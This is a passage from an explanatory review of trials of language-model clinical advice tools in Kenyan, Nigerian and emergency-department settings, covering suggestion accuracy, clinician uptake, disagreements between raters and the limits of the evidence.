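- Many clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult during the rollout. If they had learned from it, as the falling rate of first-check red flags suggests, the two groups would have started closer together.
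- The trial added no incentives to follow the advice. In the rollout, the effect on treatment was small until Penda began coaching.

Deaths and hospital admissions matter more than a return visit, but they were too rare to compare, occurring in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. They therefore warn against taking the lack of a difference as proof that the tool is equally safe.

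### Two examinations of the same patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had two people examine every patient so that the study didn't rely on notes alone. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it or left it unchanged. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Nobody carried out the health worker's plans, so the study can't show how those plans would have affected patients.

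Afterwards, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans, unlabelled and in random order. The study covered 660 patients and 21 health workers between January and May 2025. Because a software fault at first always showed physicians the original plan first, the ratings below come from 450 later patients.

| Problem found by the physician | Original plan | Revised plan | Statistically significant change? |
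|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64% | 63% | No |
| A missing diagnosis | 43% | 43% | No |
| A missing drug | 38% | 36% | Yes |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | 39% | Yes |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8 | 10 | Yes |

The original plans left plenty of room for improvement, and the workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. They also reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. All 36 Penda clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult likewise said it improved the quality of their care. Clinicians' satisfaction is evidently a poor substitute for measuring the quality of care.

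Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests as a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a clinician had ordered them. After the model's comments, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, which avoided some waste. But they also ordered 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which found anaemia. About 11% of all adults screened had it, so the model's comments did not direct the extra tests to the right people.

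For one patient with malaria, the model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker misunderstood, deleted the test and kept the drug.

### Which suggestions the workers followed

The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes to the worker's plan per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each change with the plan of the physician who had examined the patient. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

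Workers followed 34% of the suggestions overall. They accepted 37% of those that would bring them closer to the physician and 34% of those that would take them further away. The arrangement assumes that clinicians will filter out bad advice, but these workers could barely tell it from good advice, even though their training for the study had warned them that the feedback might be wrong.

These workers were less highly trained and had difficult patients, 77% of whom they said they would normally have referred to a physician. A critic is most useful to people who lack some knowledge, but they need some of that knowledge to judge its comments. Abaluck and colleagues also had no control over how good the physicians' plans were. A suggestion that differs from a physician's plan may still be sensible, so the 35% is not a rate of harmful advice.

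This is one reason 92% of red flags could look appropriate in Kenya while only 53% of suggestions matched the physician's direction in Nigeria. The Kenyan panel judged whether the advice was reasonable given the record, while the Nigerian comparison measured whether the suggestions led towards what a physician did after seeing the patient. The Kenyan figure also covers only the tool's most serious warnings.

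### Why readers of notes and examiners of patients disagree

Abaluck and colleagues had two academic physicians review the notes of each of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the examining physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the original and revised plans. The academic physicians found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans than of the originals, a difference of 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the examining physicians found a difference of only 4 points, which could be chance.

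If a note omits an important finding, a language model's suggestions can raise a plan's score from someone who reads the note but not from a physician who examines the patient. Suppose a health worker doesn't notice that a feverish child has a stiff neck, and writes "fever, headache, flu" in the note. The model suggests adding advice on fluids and when to return. A reader gives the revised plan a higher score because it fits the note better. A physician who has felt the child's neck gives both plans the same low score, because neither mentions meningitis. Neither the model nor the reader can see what the note omits, and the model's comments mostly improve what the reader can check.

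This explanation applies well to the raters at Penda, who had only the clinicians' records, but less well to the academic reviewers in Kano, who also had the examining physician's note and the test results. The Kano reviewers lacked only what the physician had noticed but not written down.

To test the effect of missing findings, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the findings in each health worker's note with those the physician had recorded, kept the worker's plan, and asked the model for new comments. This closed only a small part of the gap between the model's suggestions and the physician's decisions. Suggestions about tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but those about drugs barely changed. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

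A manual review pointed to high blood pressure as another cause. In one sample of the model's feedback, the patient had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. In its first comment, the model advised measuring the pressure again, and treating it if it stayed high, before giving naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The researchers had instructed the model to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of serious heart disease.

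An academic reviewer might consider this comment the most valuable thing in the file, since untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke years later. The examining physician might think that the patient came about a sore leg and is unlikely to keep taking tablets for a condition that causes no symptoms. The reviewers, who had more training, may have been right about the long-term risk, while the physicians, who had met the patients, may have been right about what would work. Better notes would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about values.

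The comparison is also weak evidence because it rests on 59 unusual patients, and the academic and examining physicians agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether a plan would cause short-term harm. The examining physicians' much larger set of ratings is stronger evidence that the overall improvement was small.

### Use that fell during the shift

A tool can't help clinicians who stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision support system built from several language models. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of a busy emergency department could use SHAKED, while a parallel unit worked as usual. The study covered 1,138 patients.

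Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. A doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

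Yesil blames fatigue. Fatigue could plausibly explain why use fell within a shift, though the department may also have been more crowded at certain hours. It doesn't explain why use fell from week to week, because shifts presumably didn't get longer between the first week and the fourth. Some doctors may have tried the system out of curiosity and then decided it wasn't worth the time. Doctors were more likely to use it when a case involved a radiology consultation, so they seem to have been choosing where it was useful.

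Penda's AI Consult runs automatically, but a tired clinician can still click past a red warning. Neither Penda study reports whether clinicians followed flags less often late in a shift. Penda could probably check this with existing data, since the software logs the time of every flag and every change to the plan.

### Results from older models

Both Penda studies tested GPT-4o. Stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, were already available when Korom and colleagues published their results, and OpenAI and others have since released much more capable ones. Abaluck and colleagues don't name the model that commented on the Nigerian plans, but it was in use by January 2025. These results are therefore weak evidence of how good a current model's advice would be.

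A newer model might do much better in Kano, where nearly half of the suggestions led away from the physician's plan or in no clear direction. Penda has less room for that kind of improvement, because the panel already approved of 92% of the red flags and clinicians fully followed only a fifth. A stronger model could still write clearer reasons, or catch dangerous errors that GPT-4o missed and marked with a green tick. But it would have to work from the same notes, and the clinician would still have to act on what it found.
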